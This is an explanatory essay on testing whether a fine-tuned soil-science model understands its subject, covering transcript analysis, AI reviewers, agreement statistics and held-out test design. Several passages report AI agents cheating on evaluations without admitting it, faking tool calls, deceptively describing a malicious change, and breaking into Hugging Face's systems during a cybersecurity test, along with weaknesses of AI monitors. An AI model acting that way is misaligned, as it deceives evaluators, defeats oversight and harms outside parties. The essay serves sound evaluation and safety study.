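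If 0.3 percent of transcripts contain a successful cheat, an evaluator who reads a random sample of 50 has about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.997^50) of finding at least one. CAISI therefore used AI reviewers to search the full collection. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer got the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with an "other" category for new ones. Each reviewer returned its reasons, the relevant message numbers, and a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI averaged the confidence scores of several reviewers.

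CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers, because a person can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases that the reviewers never flagged. The reviewers were much more reliable when given the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook a legitimate but odd-looking solution for a cheat. AI reviewers of transcripts about soil would presumably also need an agronomist's worked answers.

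### Is reading necessary?

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely use log analysis, the systematic study of transcripts from agents (models that use tools and act over many steps). They say that a score alone can misrepresent what an agent can do, fail to predict how useful it will be in practice, and hide dangerous actions.

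The main example is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to look up bookings and follow a policy document. Its score is its chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times.

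Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They had AI judges compare the transcripts with the official answers, then checked each task by hand. Half the tasks, 25 in all, were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

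The doubling is less impressive than it looks. The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6 percent on the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues removed:

(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6

Removing any 25 tasks that nearly every model failed would have roughly doubled the average, even if the tasks were merely hard, so the evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the manual check. That check is probably sound, because Kirgis and colleagues finished their analysis before learning that another group had already found many of the same faults.

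The transcripts also showed differences between models that the scores did not. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests don't remove the need for log analysis, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. How an agent succeeds also matters, because a test is supposed to predict what will happen elsewhere. For example, a soil model that copies from an answer file will be no help with a field that isn't in the file.

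A harder objection is that AI judges make errors of their own, such as the leniency towards explanations described earlier. Kirgis and colleagues answer that checking a finished transcript for one kind of behaviour is much easier than doing the task. This is convincing for checking whether a model opened a file, but less so for judging whether a soil recommendation left out something important, which takes some of the same knowledge as making the recommendation.

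"Necessary" is also a little strong, because experts who worked through the airline tasks themselves would have found many of the faults without reading any transcripts. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that build transcript tools, so they have some interest in the conclusion. But the effort of reading existing runs is small compared with the harm of relying on a test in which half the tasks are broken.

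### Seven steps for one soil question

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a practical guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. It illustrates the steps with a search for refusals in cybersecurity tests. The soil team could use the same steps to check whether its model considers drainage before it recommends gypsum.

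1. **Define the purpose.** The team wants to know whether it can trust the model's right answers about gypsum. It records the conditions of the test, including the prompts, the available tools and any limit on the length of the trace.
2. **Prepare the logs.** The team puts every run in one database, along with the question, the mark and the version of the model. It sets aside incomplete runs and notes how many there were.
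3. **Explore them.** An agronomist reads some right answers, some wrong ones, and any successes that look suspiciously short. The agronomist notices that the model often recommends gypsum without mentioning drainage. A keyword search for "drain" gives a rough count, but it misses a trace that talks about standing water.
4. **Refine the question.** The team now asks something it can count: when the model recommends gypsum, how often does it use the drainage information in the question?
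5. **Develop a scanner.** A scanner is any automatic method of detecting a pattern. The team writes instructions for an AI scanner with four labels: uses the drainage information, mentions it without using it, ignores it, and other. The scanner has to cite the relevant passage and explain itself before it chooses a label. The instructions also state that its job is to grade the transcript, because scanners sometimes start doing the task themselves.
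6. **Validate the scanner.** Agronomists label a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the scanner's labels. The sample includes transcripts in which the scanner found nothing wrong.
7. **Use the results.** The team compares right answers with wrong ones, and the fine-tuned model with the original. It can also send any recommendation that ignores drainage to a person before a grower sees it.

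The steps don't always run in order. Dubois and colleagues found during validation that some models avoided a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they went back and added this to their definition of indirect refusal. AISI has released a free tool for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout, which it built with Meridian Labs and describes in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

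### How to make the readings reliable

The agronomist in the third step chose transcripts because they looked interesting, so the share of them with a fault isn't an estimate of the share among all transcripts. The team needs a random sample to estimate that. Even if the agronomist reads 100 random transcripts and finds no faults of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about 5 percent of the time.

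Readers also need a written coding scheme that defines the labels and when to use them. For example, it might call a trace competent only if the trace uses the right measurements, considers drainage before recommending gypsum, and makes no false claim that changes the advice. Readers asked only whether a trace seems competent may react to the prose. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a general question, reading examples, and gradually turning the question into specific conditions. Readers can then test the scheme on practice traces and fix any wording they interpret differently from one another.

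The readers should work independently and record their labels before discussing them. They should be blind to anything that might sway them, such as which model wrote the trace and what result the team hopes for. When they are judging the quality of the reasoning, it is also worth hiding whether the answer was marked correct, because a trace tends to look better to someone who knows the answer was right.

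Suppose two agronomists label the same 100 traces. They agree on 85, and each calls about 80 percent of the traces competent. They would often agree by chance alone. If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "competent" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of traces and "not competent" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two readers, corrects for this:

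κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32 ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Each called about 20 traces not competent, but they agreed on only 12 or 13 of those, so the team can't rely on one reader to identify incompetent reasoning. If each had called half the traces competent, the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

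The team should look at the 15 or so traces the readers disagreed on, clarify the scheme, and have the readers label a new sample. A higher kappa would show that the readers apply the scheme in the same way, but not that their labels are right.

Once people can apply the scheme consistently, an AI classifier can apply it to thousands of traces, if the team checks its labels against human ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the classifier when the fault is rare. Suppose 50 traces in 1,000 ignore drainage, and the classifier flags 60 traces, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 67 percent. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 80 percent. It labels 97 percent of the traces correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would get 95 percent. The team also has to read some unflagged traces, or it won't learn about the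 ten cases that the classifier missed.

The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built matched a human reader's labels for 99.0 percent of the validation sample. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the human labels. The team also rewrote the definition of an indirect refusal and then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. A fresh set would have been a better test, since a definition written to fix errors in one set of transcripts may not work as well on others. Soil reasoning would be harder to classify, so a classifier for it would probably match experts' labels less often.

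### Finding a hypothesis and confirming it

Reading is a good way to come up with hypotheses, but the traces that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it. Suppose the soil team reads 40 traces and compares the right and wrong answers on 20 features, such as length, units and whether the model mentions clay. If none of the features matters and each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking important by luck, the chance that at least one will look important is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The team should write down the pattern it thinks it has found, then count how often it occurs in traces that nobody has read yet.

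Fresh traces can confirm a correlation without showing that one thing causes the other. Suppose the model's answer is right in 90 of 100 traces that use the drainage information and in 60 of 100 that ignore it. Answers that use the information are then 1.5 times as likely to be right, a risk ratio of 90 / 60. But the model may ignore drainage mostly on long, complicated questions that it would get wrong anyway. Kirgis and colleagues recommend calculating such ratios but warn against drawing causal conclusions from them without an experiment.

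In research on explaining models' behaviour, Anthropic tests explanations by changing one thing and running the model again. It uses experiments because the true causes are usually unknown, so researchers can't check an explanation against them directly. Its system detects an odd behaviour, edits the prompt in ways that should affect that behaviour if a proposed explanation is right, and measures the effect of each edit over 30 responses.

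Some transcript tools support a similar method within a run. With Docent, which the research organisation Transluce introduced in 2025, an evaluator can edit a run partway through and resume it. The soil team could stop a run just after the model reads the laboratory report, add a line about water standing in the field for weeks, and resume the run 30 times with the line and 30 times without it. The team could then count how often the model recommends gypsum in each set. With so few runs, only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

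Transluce used Docent to analyze GPT-4o's runs on a test called InterCode and found that the model kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing the packages raised the share of tasks it solved from 68.6 to 78 percent, which confirmed that the problem found in the transcripts had lowered its score.

### Why a bad route is easier to establish

If a transcript shows the soil model opening an answer file and copying out "sodic", that right answer is no longer evidence that the model understands soil. One line of the transcript can be enough to establish the copying. That line is fairly solid evidence because the software that runs the tools normally records what they did, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the model's description. The model may still understand soil well enough to have worked out the answer itself. To find out, the team would have to remove the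 file and ask again.

No single line of a trace can establish understanding, because the model may have used a shortcut it never wrote down. Suppose 10 of 100 right answers come from shortcuts, and a careful reader catches six. Four of the remaining 94 also come from shortcuts, and the reader can't tell which of the other 90 questions the model could still have answered if they had been slightly different.

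Evidence on cheating shows that a trace can leave out a lot. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations attempted it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1 percent. In the runs where AISI had access to the full reasoning, models often cheated without discussing it in the trace. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it sets how much it writes at each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

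When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI tested an AI monitor on cases that people had identified, then used it to find the cheating by reading the models' actions as well as their reasoning. A reader who checks only the reasoning trace could miss a shortcut that is obvious from the tool calls.

### Inferring motives from traces

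Why a model did something is harder to establish than what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, often millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared.

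To find out why the agents had joined the attack, METR had AI readers tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The readers tagged 97 as interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked, and classified this as the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30, they judged the main motive to be finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

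The agents' conduct gives the first motive some independent support. By then, they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, so they had little need to steal them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, which would give them a reason to learn more about the scorer. But METR learned about this belief from the agents' messages and traces, so the support isn't fully independent.

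METR checked how complete its records were by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the runs that had produced them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. However, most of the transcripts had small gaps, and about 7 percent contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but even a record of actions can be unreliable if a model can tamper with it.

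The AI readers were a bigger weakness. METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. As a reader, it made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reader suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh.

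The investigators tried to check this work by hand, but the traces were hard to follow without a lot of context, and the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. A blind comparison with human labels, even for 20 of the 100 agents, would have given some idea of how reliable the motive tags were. METR also couldn't test the motives by experiment, because OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. Nobody could resume one of those agents' runs, tell the agent exactly how the scorer worked, and see whether it still joined the attack.

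Some of METR's conclusions about the agents' reasoning are better supported than others. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one noted that "the user only authorizes target server". Readers can check a quotation like that in the transcript, and it is good evidence that the agent had noticed the limit. The figure of 60 agents with the same main motive is better treated as a hypothesis, because it depends on an AI reader's interpretation of 100 very long transcripts.

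## Designing a held-out test of domain understanding

Reading transcripts can explain how a model reached its answers, but the soil team's claim is about questions the model hasn't been asked yet. To support it, the team needs the model's score on a fair sample of such questions and a baseline to compare it with. A score of 75 percent on new soil problems would be no sign that the fine-tuning had worked if the original model also scored 75 percent.

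### Four models

The team should give the same questions to four models:

- the original model, before any fine-tuning
- a style control, trained on text in the voice of the soil books but with the facts scrambled
- a plain-facts model, trained on the true facts as short statements in everyday words
- the fully trained model, which learned from the textbooks, field guides and reports as they stand

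The most important comparison is between the fully trained model and the style control. Both should sound like soil scientists, but only the fully trained model was trained on true facts. If it scores higher on soil questions, its voice can't explain the difference. The plain-facts model shows whether the facts can be learned from this much training, and whether the textbook voice helps or hinders learning.

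To make the style control, the team could randomly swap the numbers, substances and effects in its own books, leaving the sentences otherwise unchanged. It should scramble each document separately, so that gypsum supplies calcium in one, potassium in another and iron in a third. If every document contained the same false claim, the model might learn it, just as models in the implanted-fact experiments learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

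Training the style control on nonsense, even inconsistent nonsense, could damage what the model already knew about soil. The fully trained model could then beat the control without having learned anything, so it should also have to beat the original model. To check that the control matches the fully trained model's style, the team should ask a few readers whether they can tell the two models' traces apart.

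The three trained models should get the same amount of text and the same number of passes over it. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give different results, so it is worth training each version three times if the budget allows. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a study of what models infer from facts they learn in fine-tuning, added question-and-answer pairs to the training documents to get the model used to the test format. The soil team could do the same for all three trained models, using questions about subjects other than soil.

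### Five sets of questions

Suppose one survey report in the training text says that sodium takes up 18 percent of the exchange capacity of a river-terrace clay. A textbook elsewhere in the training text gives 15 percent as the threshold for sodic soil. No document says that the terrace clay is sodic.

| Question set | Example | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded training facts | A grower asks in a phone message how much of the terrace clay's capacity sodium takes up | The model can recall the fact outside its original sentence |
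| Unstated consequences | Is the terrace clay sodic? | The model can put two facts together |
| New cases needing several facts | The terrace clay lies over a layer that water can't get through, and the grower wants to spread gypsum. What should happen first? | The model can choose the relevant facts and use them |
| Unrelated subjects | A question about contract law | The training changed the model's general ability |
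| False premises and invented terms | What is a safe Halvorsen index for wheat? | The model can tell soil science from something that sounds like it |

The new case has a definite answer, which is to deal with the drainage. The questions in this set should vary in topic, wording and difficulty.

Questions about unstated consequences should include reversals, such as which of the surveyed soils has a sodium share of 18 percent. Zhao and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning on styles with fine-tuning on facts, cite earlier findings that a model trained on "A is B" often can't recall that B is A. A person who knew the survey could easily answer questions in both directions.

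The Halvorsen index in the trick question does not exist, and an expert would say they had never heard of it. As in the test with faulty and correct laboratory reports, each trick question needs to be paired with a question about something real, such as the safe level of salt for wheat. The team can give credit only when the model handles both questions correctly.

### Facts that nobody could infer

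Some held-out questions seem hard but don't test understanding, because understanding the domain doesn't help answer them. For example, if the training text never gives the laboratory's sample number for the terrace clay, a model can't work it out from soil science.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) show the difference in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the official identifiers of medical and biological terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Over 20 rounds of training on 800 terms from one catalogue, the model's accuracy on those same terms rose from 2.8 to 71.9 percent.

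For a second catalogue, they trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had originally got wrong. The model got only 5.8 percent of these right, even though they counted a term as correct if the model got it right after any of the 20 rounds. Most of the identifiers are arbitrary, so learning 400 of them did little to help the model with the rest.

The model was more likely to succeed where it had some prior knowledge. The researchers had asked the original model for each identifier 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted it as having latent knowledge if it was right at least once. Fine-tuning seems to have helped the model recall some of this knowledge.

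The soil team should therefore ask whether an expert could answer each held-out question from the training text and ordinary background knowledge. If not, the question belongs in a separate set to test what the model learned before fine-tuning. The team can run the 50-sample check on the original model to see how much it had already learned.

### Fresh and altered questions in mathematics

Two studies from 2024 showed how much a score can depend on the choice of questions. Both started from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that many models had probably seen in training.

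In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people had written to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation accounted for only part of its GSM8K score.

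The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers checked this carefully. Annotators who tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes. A second person also had to solve every problem without seeing the intended answer. Only 1,419 of 2,108 drafts passed this check, so the soil team should expect to discard a good share of the questions it writes.

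*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data and were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

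The most striking result in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a remark to maths problems that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65 percent on problems like this.

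The evidence on changed names and numbers has not held up well. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* ran significance tests on the published scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. The new numbers were also often larger, so a model could set up the problem correctly and still make an arithmetic error. In the paper's own example, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only numbers from 100 to 500.

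Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and found a significant drop in eight. They had results for every question and could match each variant with its original, which probably explains why they found more drops than the tutorial did. Four of the eight drops were no longer significant after allowing for larger numbers. Five of the eight were no longer significant under any of four other ways of prompting the model.

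These reanalyses don't rule out a drop in the other models. With only 100 original questions, a fall of a few points is easy to miss, and the ICLR tutorial did find weak evidence of a decline across the models taken together. But the data couldn't support a general verdict on whether language models can reason.

The irrelevant remarks significantly lowered the scores of every model tested in 2024, possibly because some of the remarks could seem relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, reports tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on new problems of this type. Scores fell about as much as before until the researchers removed every problem with a remark that a sensible reader might think relevant. On the remaining problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

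GPT-5.5 judged which remarks were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945, so it may have selected the ones that AI models can easily ignore. But when a second AI auditor kept about three times as many, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The old result is therefore poor evidence about current leading models. It also shows a risk in writing trick questions with supposedly irrelevant details, because a grower who mentions a detail usually has a reason.

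A small fine-tuned model may be more fragile than Claude Opus. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) describes four 7-billion-parameter agents trained to carry out simulated science tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered their scores by 10 to 20 percent. Most of the drop came from synonyms for the objects, while different words for the actions made almost no difference. The agents still knew what the synonyms meant, since they did about as well on a test of this as the model had before training, but they failed to use that knowledge in the task. The soil team should therefore replace technical terms with the words growers use, as well as rearranging sentences.

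*MatheMagic* (2025) reports a similar weakness with new kinds of task. The researchers changed the rules of mathematics in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all but one of the changes. The model didn't learn a general skill that carried over to the change it hadn't seen. A soil team that trained and tested a model on the same few types of question would miss such a failure.

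### Reasoning outside the training range

A much-discussed paper from Arizona State University makes a broader claim. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning works on problems close to the training data and breaks down even a moderate distance away. (This is a different Zhao from the one who led the fine-tuning experiments.)

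The researchers trained models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One operation, rotation, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another, shift, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem asks for two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

The models were right 100 percent of the time when the test used the same combinations as the training. In one experiment, the training included every combination except two shifts. When the test asked for two shifts, the models always got the intermediate string right but got the answer right 0.01 percent of the time.

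The error may have come from the choice of training problems. In every problem that began with a shift, the next operation was a rotation, so a model could learn to rotate after every shift without using the instruction. Given APPLE and two shifts, it would correctly write PPLEA and then answer CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

The reverse also happened. When models trained only on rotation followed by shift were given problems in the opposite order, they always gave the right answer but always wrote the wrong intermediate string. For example, they wrote NCCYR instead of PPLEA, though either order ends in CCYRN. A marker who saw only the answers would have given these models full marks, whereas in the first experiment a reader could have approved every line of the trace except the last.

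Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is far too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The current version of the paper partly answers this by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion, which show similar trends. Goedecke also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake. This seems right, and it limits what the puzzles can show about a model that diagnoses a field. The paper also doesn't compare the models with people, who reason badly outside their own subjects too.

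The paper proves that a model's error on new problems is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test problems. Because this is only an upper limit, it allows for failure far from the training data but doesn't predict it. The failures were also easy to fix. The model quickly learned the missing combination when the researchers included it in about 1.5 of every 10,000 examples in further training.

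Other work finds that models can go well beyond the problems they trained on. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) study models that have learned each step of a task but have never seen the whole task. They prove a limit of roughly this form:

error on the whole task ≤ C × (error on step 1 + error on step 2 + … + error on the last step)

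The constant C depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. In the simplest case, a model that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps will go wrong in at most 10 percent of ten-step problems. The experiments support this, since models generalized from shorter chains to longer ones they hadn't seen. They did so reliably only when the text recorded the current state, so that each step had the information it needed. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model trained on problems of at most four steps also handled longer ones.

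The two sets of results are compatible. Liang and colleagues assume the model has practised each step in the kind of situation where it will need it. The letter-puzzle models had practised the shift, but never straight after another shift. The novelty of the whole problem seems to matter less than the novelty of its steps.

For each new case, the soil team should list the steps in an expert's solution and record which of them appear in the training text. It should also look for habits the model could have learned from that text. If every textbook example of sodic soil ends with a recommendation to apply gypsum, the test should include sodic soils for which gypsum is the wrong first step.

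### How many questions

The soil team began with ten questions. Suppose the model had answered eight of them correctly. The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies that would be reasonably compatible with that score:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.8), *n* is the number of questions (10), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from 49 to 94 percent, so on yes-or-no questions the model could be anywhere from little better than chance to excellent.

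The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 55 to 105 percent, even though a score can't exceed 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints* warns that such error bars usually understate the uncertainty on small, specialised tests, often by a lot.

Comparing two models takes many more questions. Suppose the style control would get 60 percent of all possible new cases right and the fully trained model 75 percent. The number of questions that each model must answer is about

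*n* = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15² ≈ 150

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Small differences are expensive to detect:

| True accuracies | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 29 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
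| 60% and 75% | 150 |
| 60% and 70% | 354 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |

The formula treats the two models' results as unrelated. Since both answer the same questions, the team can instead analyze only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models differ in this way on a quarter of the questions, a test of about 85 questions is enough to detect the same 15-point difference. The team won't know that rate in advance, so planning for 150 is safer.

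The questions also have to be independent. Suppose the team writes 30 problems and words each one five ways. That makes 150 questions, but a model that can't solve a problem in one wording will often fail it in the others. If *m* is the number of versions of each problem and *r* is the correlation between results on two versions, the questions are worth

150 / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 150 / 3, or 50. The 5,000 variants in GSM-Symbolic came from only 100 problems, which is why Długosz and colleagues and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treated the variants of each problem as a group. The soil team can still use several wordings, but it should count problems when it decides whether the test is big enough.

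Five sets of 150 questions make 750. If that is too many, the team could write 150 questions for the new cases, which matter most to its claim, and 50 for each of the other four sets. The smaller sets would reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

### Fixing the questions and the rules

A test question that was already on the internet does less damage in this design than in an ordinary benchmark, because all four models share the same original training and the leak could help all of them. Leaks into the fine-tuning text are worse because they help only some of the models. The team should search that text for each question and answer, including close paraphrases, and the people who choose the training material shouldn't see the test.

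The soil team should also run the models on its own machines or use a service that keeps no data, as First Proof did for its later rounds. The GSM1k researchers had to send their questions to companies to test closed models, so they held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked. The soil team could hold back about 30 problems for the same reason.

Before running the test, the team should write down how it will analyse the results. The plan should name the main comparison, such as the fully trained model against the style control on new cases, and the size of difference that would matter to a grower. It should also cover how to mark answers, what to do with blank ones, and when to throw out a question. Five question sets and six possible pairs of models give 30 comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, one or two would probably look significant by luck. The team can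 report all 30, but it shouldn't pick the best one afterwards and base its claim on it.

Fluent explanations can sway markers, so each question should ask for a short final answer, and the markers should see only that answer and the agronomist's answer key.

### Giving each model a fair chance

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks knowledge only if the model had a reasonable opportunity to show that knowledge. Several failures in the repeat tests of GSM-Symbolic had other causes. The model phi-2 had trouble solving variants in ordinary language, but not when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to the computer. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when the prompt asked for an unfamiliar format. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it couldn't follow the format and solve the problem at the same time.

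The limit on answer length can matter too. The GSM1k researchers raised theirs from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some models ran out of space before finishing.

The soil team should therefore write about 40 practice questions that won't appear in the test and use them to find a good prompt for each model. It should try the same number of prompts on every model, including the original and the style control. If the team spent a week on the prompt for its own model and five minutes on the others, the scores would reflect that difference in effort. Models should also have a calculator unless the team wants to test arithmetic.

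A useful check is to ask some of the failed questions again with the necessary facts in the prompt. If the model now succeeds, it can reason with the facts but didn't recall them the first time. If it still fails, training it on more textbooks is unlikely to help.

### When to read the traces

The best time to start reading traces is before the test, while the team is still working on the practice questions. An agronomist might notice that the model recommends gypsum whenever the word "sodic" appears. The team can't conclude anything from a few traces, but it can write test questions that would expose such a habit. It can also find and fix ambiguous wording, which might have improved the kiwi problem.

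The team then stops reading traces until it has run the test, marked the answers and recorded the scores. Otherwise, someone who has just read an impressive trace may accept a wrong answer as close enough.

Afterwards, the traces can help explain the scores. The team might randomly draw 40 traces with right answers and 40 with wrong ones from each model's new cases, remove the model's name and the mark, and give them to agronomists with a written coding scheme. Two agronomists should label each trace so the team can check how well they agree. The agronomists may recognise the plain-facts model by its prose, but they shouldn't be able to tell the fully trained model from the style control. If traces with wrong answers omit drainage much more often than those with right answers, the team has a possible explanation to test on new questions.

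The team shouldn't use the traces to change the scores, with one exception that it should put in its plan. If a transcript shows that a question was broken or that a model found the answer in a file, the team should drop that question for all four models.

Some evidence suggests that how smoothly a model's traces read is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) tested seven models on four sets of questions and used a classifier to count contradictions between neighbouring sentences in the traces. Across the 28 combinations of model and question set, coherence by this measure had no significant correlation with accuracy. With so few data points, only a correlation of about 0.37 or more would have been significant, so a weak link may exist. The measure would also miss a contradiction between the first paragraph of a trace and the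 last.

### Three possible results

Suppose each set has 150 independent questions. The table gives invented percentage scores for the original model and the style control, then three possible sets of scores for the other two models.

| Model | Reworded facts | Unstated consequences | New cases | Unrelated subjects | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 52 | 58 | 70 | 60 |
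| Style control | 54 | 50 | 60 | 69 | 44 |
| Result A: plain facts | 84 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 62 |
| Result A: fully trained | 57 | 52 | 61 | 69 | 45 |
| Result B: plain facts | 86 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 61 |
| Result B: fully trained | 85 | 54 | 61 | 70 | 46 |
| Result C: plain facts | 86 | 75 | 72 | 71 | 76 |
| Result C: fully trained | 87 | 77 | 75 | 70 | 79 |

In result A, the fully trained model does about as well as the style control on everything. It has learned to sound like a soil scientist, and the team should withdraw its claim. Its score on false premises is worse than the original model's, so the new voice seems to have made it more willing to explain things that don't exist. A small gain in knowledge is still possible, because a difference of 3 points on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points. The plain-facts model learned a good deal from the same facts, so the team should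 rewrite its textbooks in a plainer form and try again.

In result B, the fully trained model has learned the facts but mostly can't apply them. It can report the terrace clay's sodium share and the 15 percent threshold, yet it does no better than the style control when asked whether the clay is sodic. The team could use it to look up facts, with some care about invented terms, but not to advise growers. The plain-facts model has the same weakness, so the textbook voice isn't the cause. Asking the failed questions again with the facts in the prompt would show whether the model has trouble recalling the facts or reasoning with them.

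Result C supports the team's claim. The fully trained model beats both the original and the style control on every soil set, including cases that need several facts at once. On new cases, it leads the style control by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Scores on unrelated subjects haven't changed, so a general improvement in reasoning probably doesn't explain these results. The plain-facts model does nearly as well, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the knowledge rather than the voice.

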